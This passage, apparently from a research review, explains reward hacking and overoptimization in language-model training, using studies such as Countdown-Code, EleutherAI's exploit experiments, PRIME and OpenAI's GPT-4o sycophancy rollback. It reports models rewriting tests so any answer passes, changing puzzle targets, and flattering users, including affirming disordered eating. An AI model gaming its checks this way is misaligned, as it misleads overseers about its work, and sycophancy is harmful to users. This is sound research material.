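| Any one requirement | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

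The exploit took over first when the visible task was hopeless, somewhat later when it was trivial, and last when the model could still improve at it. The optimum does little to explain this order, because a text that meets the requirements and contains "silver" gets the highest reward under all of these scoring rules.

Prime Intellect attributes the pattern to competing gradients (a gradient is the direction and strength of the push that an update gives to the parameters). Each attempt yields very little information, roughly whether it was better or worse than the average. On this account, the parts of the reward compete for limited influence over each update. If the visible score is improving, it has most of the influence. If every attempt gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden reward affects the update. The company therefore recommends tasks of moderate difficulty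 as a partial defence against exploits.

The formulas support the second half of this account, but not the budget. Suppose that including "silver" had no effect on the visible score and that separate logits controlled the word and the score. The average reward would then be a sum of two independent parts, and the plain gradient would make "silver" more common at the same speed in all five rows. The visible task can therefore slow the exploit only if something links them.

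In the three-option example, the link was that a response could be intended or exploitative but not both. Here a text can satisfy the requirements and also contain "silver", so that link is absent. Shared parameters, a cap on the total size of each update, or noise from the visible score could each provide another, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. The order of the five rows is evidence that difficulty matters, but only weak evidence about why it does.

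In one variation, Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The company expected this conflict to hinder the exploit, but the exploit spread more readily. It attributes this to the visible score, which stopped improving early because so many words contain a "v". Another possible reason is that a text containing "every" or "have" has already broken the rule, so adding "silver" doesn't lower its score any further.

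Instructions had similarly awkward effects. With no extra instruction, the exploit took off at step 64. With an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, it took off at step 41, perhaps because the instruction put related words into the model's context. Telling the model it could optimize for any scoring pattern also made the exploit take off earlier, at step 51. In a three-billion-parameter version of the model, the ban on metals again made it take off earlier, at step 53 instead of 66, but with the permissive instruction it didn't take off within 100 steps. Because the permissive instruction had opposite effects in the two versions, all of these comparisons should be treated with care, since the post gives a single figure for each condition and no spread across repeated runs.

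Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden score varied between attempts. The share of texts containing "silver", p, stayed near zero at first, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. In every run where the exploit took over, the variation peaked within two steps of that point. This timing is expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

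### From a planted word to real training

The incentive view correctly predicts the direction of change for the planted word in almost every case. All six words tested in the forest stories appeared in about half the texts or more by step 100, including one with no natural connection to forests. The upper-bound view also fits, because the hidden reward is for using the word, and the word can't appear more often than at the optimum, where it is in 100% of texts. The reward doesn't predict the delay, which ranged from none to more than 100 steps across words and was twice as long in the slowest version of the visible task as in the fastest.

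It is doubtful how far the timing pattern carries over to larger systems. The model is tiny by current standards, the experimenters chose a single word as the exploit, and the results come from a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed and also promotes the company's training service. Finding an exploit in a real coding task may require the model to get several steps right together, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that an exploit's initial frequency alone doesn't determine its onset in coding runs.

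Accidental rewards for particular words do occur in large models, however. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, meant to pick out good answers, also favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The metaphors then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training.

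OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

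## Rewards that help at first and harm later

Most of the proxies that companies train on do improve answers for a while, unlike rewarding the word "silver", which never made a text about exercise any better. They help because high scores and good answers tend to go together. If the proxy is flawed, though, the improvement may stop and then reverse, which researchers call overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where the reversal comes, and later work still builds on their curves.

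### A stand-in for human judgement

Chatbot training often relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. To find out when higher scores from this model stop meaning better answers, researchers would need people to judge new answers at every stage of many training runs, which is very expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

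They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check how good its answers really were.

They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-*n*. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without training the model further.

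One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single attempt, the model rambled about mussels. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model is also fallible, and the results follow a tidy pattern only when averaged over many questions.

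### Where the peak falls

Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization has moved a policy. For each answer the optimized policy gives, one divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. A KL of 4 means, very roughly, that typical answers have become 55 (*e*⁴) times as likely. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root, *d* = √KL, behaves more like a distance.

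If R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

- Best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Broadly, α sets how much early optimization helps and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The table below uses invented values (α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning) that reproduce the general pattern of the experiments.

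| Distance *d* | KL | Answers per prompt (*n*) | Gold score, best-of-*n* | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.7 billion | −0.56 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 64 | impossibly many | – | 0.81 |

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to get the same benefit, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods.

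The reinforcement-learning formula also implies that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor, whatever the values of α and β. A policy that stops at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the best possible gain, while one that goes twice as far as the peak keeps 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the whole gain is gone. Without a penalty on KL, *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so a run that peaked after 1,000 updates would lose all its gain by about 2,700.

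All of this happens far from the proxy's optimum, which would be to answer every prompt with the highest-scoring possible text. Best-of-147 can't make any answer more than 147 times as likely as before, so it mostly selects answers the starting model already wrote occasionally. Yet in the example, optimizing beyond this point starts to reduce true quality. The upper-bound view is right that harm keeps growing on the way to the optimum on these curves, but finding the peak requires measuring true quality along the way.

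Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

### Why the gain reverses

Noise in a proxy isn't enough to produce a peak. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then answers that score two points above the mean are, on average, one point above the mean in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to α.

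They attribute the reversal, and most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimization would then produce answers much longer than any of those examples, where extra length no longer helps. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they remain when a reward model reduces many human preferences to a single number.

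This explanation fits the finding that better proxies reduced the problem. Larger proxy reward models gave a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

A KL penalty, a common safeguard, made training settle closer to the starting policy but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

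### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall has appeared with quite different proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

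*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on medical questions. The proxy was a cheap AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The decline was much larger with science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 percentage points from its peak near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

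A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount couldn't produce this pattern, because that would shift a curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's mistakes might change as the policy changes. The experiment is also weaker evidence about systems far from the optimum than it first appears, because the medical model collected 98% of the available reward on its training prompts over the last 200 steps.

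To counter this, they dropped a random share of the criteria at each step so that no single shortcut would earn reward every time. Dropping about half of them reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4 but did not eliminate the reversal.

Replacing the proxy during a run with a new reward model trained on new human feedback also helps, up to a point. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that, under simplifying assumptions, *k* rounds of this would move the peak *k* times further away and multiply the gain at the peak by *k*. They didn't expect this to hold indefinitely. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

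Not every imperfect proxy produces this rise and fall. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the rise and fall as an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, including best-of-*n*. But as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, Khalaf and colleagues also allow for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions.

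Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimization depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL that the policy may use. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on. Since logarithms grow slowly, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful KL by only about 2.3.

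Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, and clearly better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. It was harder to distinguish from log M without the square root, which fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They simulated optimization by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

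Their theory also helps to separate two effects that the original curves combine. It assumes an ideal proxy, which scores every answer at its expected true quality given the data. The true reward under such a proxy levels off but never falls, because the expected proxy score and the expected true reward are always equal. Scarce data is therefore enough to explain why improvement stops. The true reward falls only if the proxy also overrates the answers that optimization finds, as a reward model does when it gives unfamiliar answers confident high scores.

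### How small a change can do harm

Many developers limit KL, hoping to stay on the safe side of the peak. Gao and colleagues noted that this approach is weak because some large changes have no effect on reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives an example with Pythia, a family of open language models. Under a training method that rewards varied answers instead of closeness to the starting model, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models.

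*Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to show harm at a tiny distance. In this experiment on legal reasoning, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell almost from the start:

| Training step (of 476) | Reported KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.0073 over whole answers can change the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, by at most six percentage points, but accuracy fell by almost 17. The logged values may instead be averages per token (a word or part of a word), as training software often reports them. An answer of 400 tokens would then have a KL of about 3. Chance could also account for part of the fall, since it amounts to 14 questions.

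Training clearly made the model less accurate. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The early checkpoints show that accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training, with no sign of a long period in which the reward helped.

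### The angle between the proxy and the goal

Karwowski and colleagues attribute the reversal to the turns that training makes when it reaches a face of their solid of achievable policies. A policy is on a face when it never takes some action in some situation. Training can't make that action any rarer, so it has to change something else to increase the proxy further, and its path turns.

A step raises the true reward when its angle to the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, and lowers it when the angle is greater. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the true reward's direction lies 50 degrees to the left of the proxy's. Before the first turn, the policy moves in the proxy's direction, and each unit of distance adds cos 50°, or about 0.64, to the true reward. The policy then reaches a face that forces it to turn by 60 degrees.

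| Turn at the face | Angle to the true direction | Change in proxy per unit | Change in true reward per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50° | +1.00 | +0.64 |
| 60° to the right | 110° | +0.50 | −0.34 |
| 60° to the left | 10° | +0.50 | +0.98 |

The proxy rises more slowly after the path turns, and its curve is the same whichever way the path turns. Someone who watched only the proxy couldn't tell whether the true reward had started to fall or was improving faster than ever.

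Karwowski and colleagues deal with this through an early-stopping rule based on the worst case. The designers first set an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the path has bent φ degrees away from the proxy, the direction of the true reward could be as much as φ + θ degrees away from the direction of travel, so improvement is certain only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The designers can work out φ from the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which is proportional to cos φ. They can therefore stop as soon as this gain falls below sin θ times its initial rate.

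With a limit of 50 degrees, training would stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance fell below 77% of its initial rate. In the example, the gain drops to 50% at the face, so training ends there. On the steepest path, the gain never recovers after a turn, so there is no point in waiting for a safer stretch.

Because the rule is cautious, it also ends training when the path turns left, even though continuing would have helped a great deal. In the experiments it prevented every fall in true reward, but the average loss from stopping early ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues had not expected such large losses, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential.

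The rule is hard to apply to a language model because designers would have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and know roughly how far the reward model is from what people want. A cruder approach is to stop training when an independent measure of quality drops. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after several consecutive declines on separate evaluations and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulation, it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early, compared with about 65% for a rule based on training progress. Such a method can only detect problems that the evaluations measure.

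### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

The curves so far are smooth, which gives an attentive developer some warning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) suggests that such warning may not always come. The researchers trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. When they made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, the true reward fell with five of the proxies. In four of those cases, it dropped sharply at a threshold because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour.

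In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the wait on the ramp made the average journey longer.

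Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies had been bad from the outset. In three of the four cases they tested, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for trained agents that were exploiting the difference between them. A designer who compared the two scores on a sample of the agent's behaviour might therefore have approved the proxy. In the Atari game, longer training had the same effect as a larger network did elsewhere. Both rewards rose at first, but further training on the proxy then reduced the true reward.

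These results partly support the upper-bound view, since the weaker agents usually did less damage. They also show why a developer can't predict how a stronger agent will behave from the trend among weaker ones. But more capability wasn't always worse. When the proxy rewarded surviving in the Atari game while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points.

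Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The results may differ because the simulated agents learned their tasks from scratch, so a small network may have been unable to find the exploit, whereas both language models could already write fluent answers. Two sizes are also too few to rule out a threshold. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

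### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version had been trained with a different mix of rewards. As a result, it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

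In its first account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

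The ratings are a reasonable proxy because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a more flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.15 and training makes it rarer. At 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.05 and training makes it more common. The two effects cancel at 40%, so near that point a shift of a few percentage points can reverse the direction of the pressure.

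None of this requires a model to be near the optimum of either signal. A system that maximized thumbs-up ratings might behave much more strangely than GPT-4o did. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and the model remained a general-purpose assistant that did well on the usual tests. If the company's explanation is right, the case is good evidence for the incentive view, because a modest change in what training rewarded was enough to produce a harmful change in behaviour, in the direction one would expect from the new signal. It is poor evidence about the size of such effects, because the company could not have predicted from the ratings alone how strong this one would be.

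The tests before release didn't catch it either. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their approval is weak evidence, because the new signal rewarded something close to it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

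By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

How well OpenAI tested its explanation is much less clear. It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". The obvious test is to retrain the model without the new ratings signal, then without each of the other changes, and measure sycophancy each time. OpenAI describes no such experiment in either account. It does say that the changes had looked beneficial individually, but its release process included no sycophancy evaluation, so those earlier checks may not have measured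 sycophancy.

The two accounts also describe the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. In the first, the company uses them to teach its models in general, while the second presents a reward based on them as new in this update. Perhaps only the way of using them was new. Memory is another possible cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

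OpenAI published no scores from successive checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether the update helped at first and then became harmful, or encouraged flattery from the first step. The rollback doesn't show which happened, because it removed all of the changes at once.

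## Models that left a rewarded exploit unused

A flawed reward doesn't always produce the behaviour it favours. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight open language models a reliable way to cheat and full reward for using it. Six of them hardly ever used it. Cases like this are the best evidence for the upper-bound view, because most of the models cheated far less than the optimum allowed.

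The task comes from Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers by arithmetic, using each one once, to reach a target. The model receives two short Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test that checks the answer. The model must return both files, so it can rewrite the test to accept any answer.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a reward for correct formatting. The true reward, which isn't used in training, checks the answer against the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as an exploit if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. They trained the models on 4,000 puzzles with the GRPO algorithm. Each model attempted each puzzle eight times, and GRPO reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that puzzle.

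Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the reward, and they began about when their progress on the real task levelled off. The other six models got better at the puzzles. One puzzle asked for 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96. After a few failed sums, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The original puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

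A model that solved every puzzle would get as much reward as one that always rewrote the test, so the optimum doesn't require exploits here. But any model that still fails some puzzles could get more reward by rewriting the test for those.

### Adding a few bad examples

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on worked examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes tampered with the test, and those examples passed too. Nobody had planted these examples, which made up about 1.2% of the final set, or nearly 190.

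After fine-tuning on this set, the models still almost never used the exploit. They then went through the same reinforcement learning as before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had left the exploit unused the first time, adopted it within about 100 steps, and their use of it peaked at 80–90% of attempts. In a final evaluation with random sampling switched off, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used it on 96% of puzzles.

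Khalifa and colleagues also removed the bad examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Exploits stayed near zero, and by the end the model solved about 78% of puzzles. Both runs had the same reward and the same optimum. This model missed roughly a fifth of the available reward, all of which it could have earned by rewriting the test.

They varied the share of bad examples in a fixed fine-tuning set of 2,000 to see how much it matters for three smaller models. The table gives the approximate exploit rate at which each model levelled off.

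| Share of bad examples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

In all three models, the exploit appeared latest when the share was 5%. The share changed only how soon the exploit took over in Llama-3.2-3B, but in the two Qwen models it also changed how far the exploit spread.

The number of bad examples seems to matter less than their share. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on the large set, which contained nearly 190 bad examples, but reached about 80% after training on a small set with 100. However, the large set also contained many more correct solutions, which may have made the exploit less useful. That could also explain why Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with 5% bad examples, even though it reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone.

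The examples may also have influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, always changed the target. Both exploits earn the full reward, so the reward can't explain this difference. The models also differ in size, which might explain it instead.

### Slow learning on a wider range of exploits

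EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the same difficulty with a much more varied set of tasks than a single puzzle game. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. One checker accepts any program that contains a particular comment, while another recomputes the expected answers from inputs that the program may have altered. The problem descriptions include hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

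EleutherAI tried many variations of training, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstates the amount of exploitation, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the faulty checker missed.

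The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 types left out of those examples. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen used them in fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI suspects that this is related to the slow reinforcement learning. The 750 problems include fewer than 30 for each exploit type. If success with one type doesn't make a model more likely to try another, the model has to discover each type more or less separately.

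*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in which four models were trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems with three working exploits. The models had first been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing these exploits. Two models from the open Olmo family learned to use the exploits, but GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b did not.

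When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned them, even though the prompt said not to use them. The team couldn't get the larger GPT-OSS model to learn them consistently, though. The documents had taught the models about the exploits, but before reinforcement learning, this knowledge had mostly not made the models more likely to use them.

### Why the exploits stayed unused

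One explanation is that the optimum was irrelevant to these models, because their habits came from earlier training and reinforcement learning only improved skills they were already using. The other is that the reward did favour the exploit, but the models tried it too rarely for training to reinforce it, as one would expect from the formulas for growth from a small initial share.

Rarity could easily have this effect in Countdown-Code. Training makes five passes over 4,000 puzzles with eight attempts at each, or 160,000 attempts in total. A model that tampers with the files once in 10,000 attempts would do so about 16 times during the run. If the rate is one in a million, there is an 85% chance that it never does.

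Raising an exploit's starting frequency without changing the reward would help distinguish the two explanations. If the optimum is irrelevant, this should make little difference to what reinforcement learning does next. The runs with bad examples therefore support the second explanation, but not conclusively, because fine-tuning on such examples might change much more than the exploit's frequency. A proper test also needs models that already use the exploit but receive no reward for it.

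*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) comes close to this design. Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another AI model judging its answers. Some judges accept nonsense such as a lone curly bracket or "Thought process:". Before this training, the model almost never gave such answers, and only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known patterns. Lyu and colleagues raised the frequency by fine-tuning the model on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The results below are for hard problems, with three runs per cell.

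| Starting frequency | Judge often accepts such answers | Judge almost never accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | No exploit took off | Not tested |
| Raised by fine-tuning | An exploit took off in all three runs | No exploit took off |

The exploit took off only when it was rewarded and started at a reasonable frequency. Each cell had only three runs, but the counts make the result more convincing. At the exploit's natural frequency, the model would give about eight of these answers in a run of 76,800. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, an exploit took off only after it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

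Other results support this. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per prompt can make an exploit appear earlier, and Golechha and colleagues had to encourage more exploration before their models learned exploits from documents alone.

Rarity only partly explains why models leave exploits unused. On easy problems, Lyu and colleagues found that no exploit became common in any run, even when the judge was expected to reward one about nine times per step. The model already earned a reward for about 61–67% of its early answers, so an exploit that worked 60% of the time was no better than an ordinary attempt.

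Even an exploit that always works gets a weaker push when honest attempts often succeed. GRPO, as Lyu and colleagues used it, subtracts the average score of the eight attempts and divides by their spread. If a share q of the attempts earn a reward, each of those attempts is reinforced with a strength of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The exploit's scaled advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only success among the eight attempts, and about 0.5 if six of them succeed. If Countdown-Code used the same scaling, training would have reinforced tampering less as its models got better at the puzzles. Some of them may have avoided the exploit partly because they learned the task first.

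The incentive view can explain this, because how strongly training pushes a model toward an exploit depends on what else the model can already do, which the optimum doesn't show. Khalifa and colleagues also weakened the push by cutting the reward for exploits by 25%, 50% or 75% in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cut kept exploits below 20% of attempts, and larger cuts led to fewer exploits, even though an exploit still earned more than a failed attempt.

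### The model that kept resisting

Llama-3.1-8B is the best remaining case for the first explanation. It went through the same fine-tuning on bad examples and the same reinforcement learning as the other models, but its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout. Its size doesn't explain this, since Qwen models of similar size took up the exploit. More generally, model size doesn't reliably predict exploitation. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model exploited its reward far less than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (8% against 45–50%). In Countdown-Code, however, a 3-billion-parameter model learned the exploit unaided, while most of the larger models did not.

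Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B's earlier training may be responsible, which is compatible with either explanation. Sampling the model perhaps 100,000 times after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning could help distinguish the two. If it tampers with the files far less often than the Qwen models do, rarity is probably enough to explain its resistance. If it tampers about as often, is rewarded for it and still doesn't change, something else is blocking the update.

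A much longer run would help only a little. If the exploit eventually became common, that would count against the first explanation, but if it didn't, that would prove little, because even the simple three-option learner could take hundreds of thousands of steps to return to its best option.

Measuring how often a very rare exploit occurs takes many samples, so EleutherAI tried to estimate the frequency indirectly. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, the "donor", to produce exploits. They took a few opening words from the donor's reasoning that tend to lead to an exploit, and had the original model continue from them. They then weighted each resulting exploit by the original model's probability of writing that opening divided by the donor's. For instance, if the donor writes an opening one time in ten and the original model one time in a million, an exploit that follows it counts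 as 0.00001 of an exploit.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b as it gradually learned exploits through fine-tuning, which was easier to control than reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about three in 10,000, but the estimate was three in a billion. Early estimates were a few hundred to 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates was more useful. It correctly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. But most of those ten came from models trained on unrelated material, which made the two groups much easier to tell apart than they would be in a real run.

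The estimates were too low because they assumed that a model reasons about an exploit before using it. Researchers read the reasoning behind 56 exploits from an early checkpoint and found no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in more than 60% of cases. In those cases, the model had been trying to solve the problem and had written code that happened to fool the checker. At a later checkpoint, only about 17% of exploits looked accidental. Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so a developer who searches only for signs of intent can badly underestimate how often the model produces exploits that training can reinforce.

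## When exploits take over in coding runs

Exploits became common in three sets of coding experiments from 2026, so their records show what happens before exploits take over. In each, a model wrote programs and was rewarded according to a flawed check, which it could pass for full reward without solving the problem.

### What changes before exploits are common

The June 2026 study *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, on about 3,200 competition problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. A complete suite, not used in training, measured true success. An attempt counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

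Proxy success climbed to 0.86. True success also rose, peaking at 0.49 near step 100, but then fell to 0.12, by which time about 65% of attempts were exploits. The fall began well before exploits were frequent. For a while, the model wrote more and more programs that passed the incomplete test suite but only part of the complete one. These don't count as exploits under this definition, so a developer who counted only exploits would have noticed the problem late.

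At each checkpoint, the researchers also tested what the model could explain about its situation. They showed it the same set of programs, some of which were exploits, and asked three questions about each. Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and human annotators agreed with the grades in 92% of the cases they audited.

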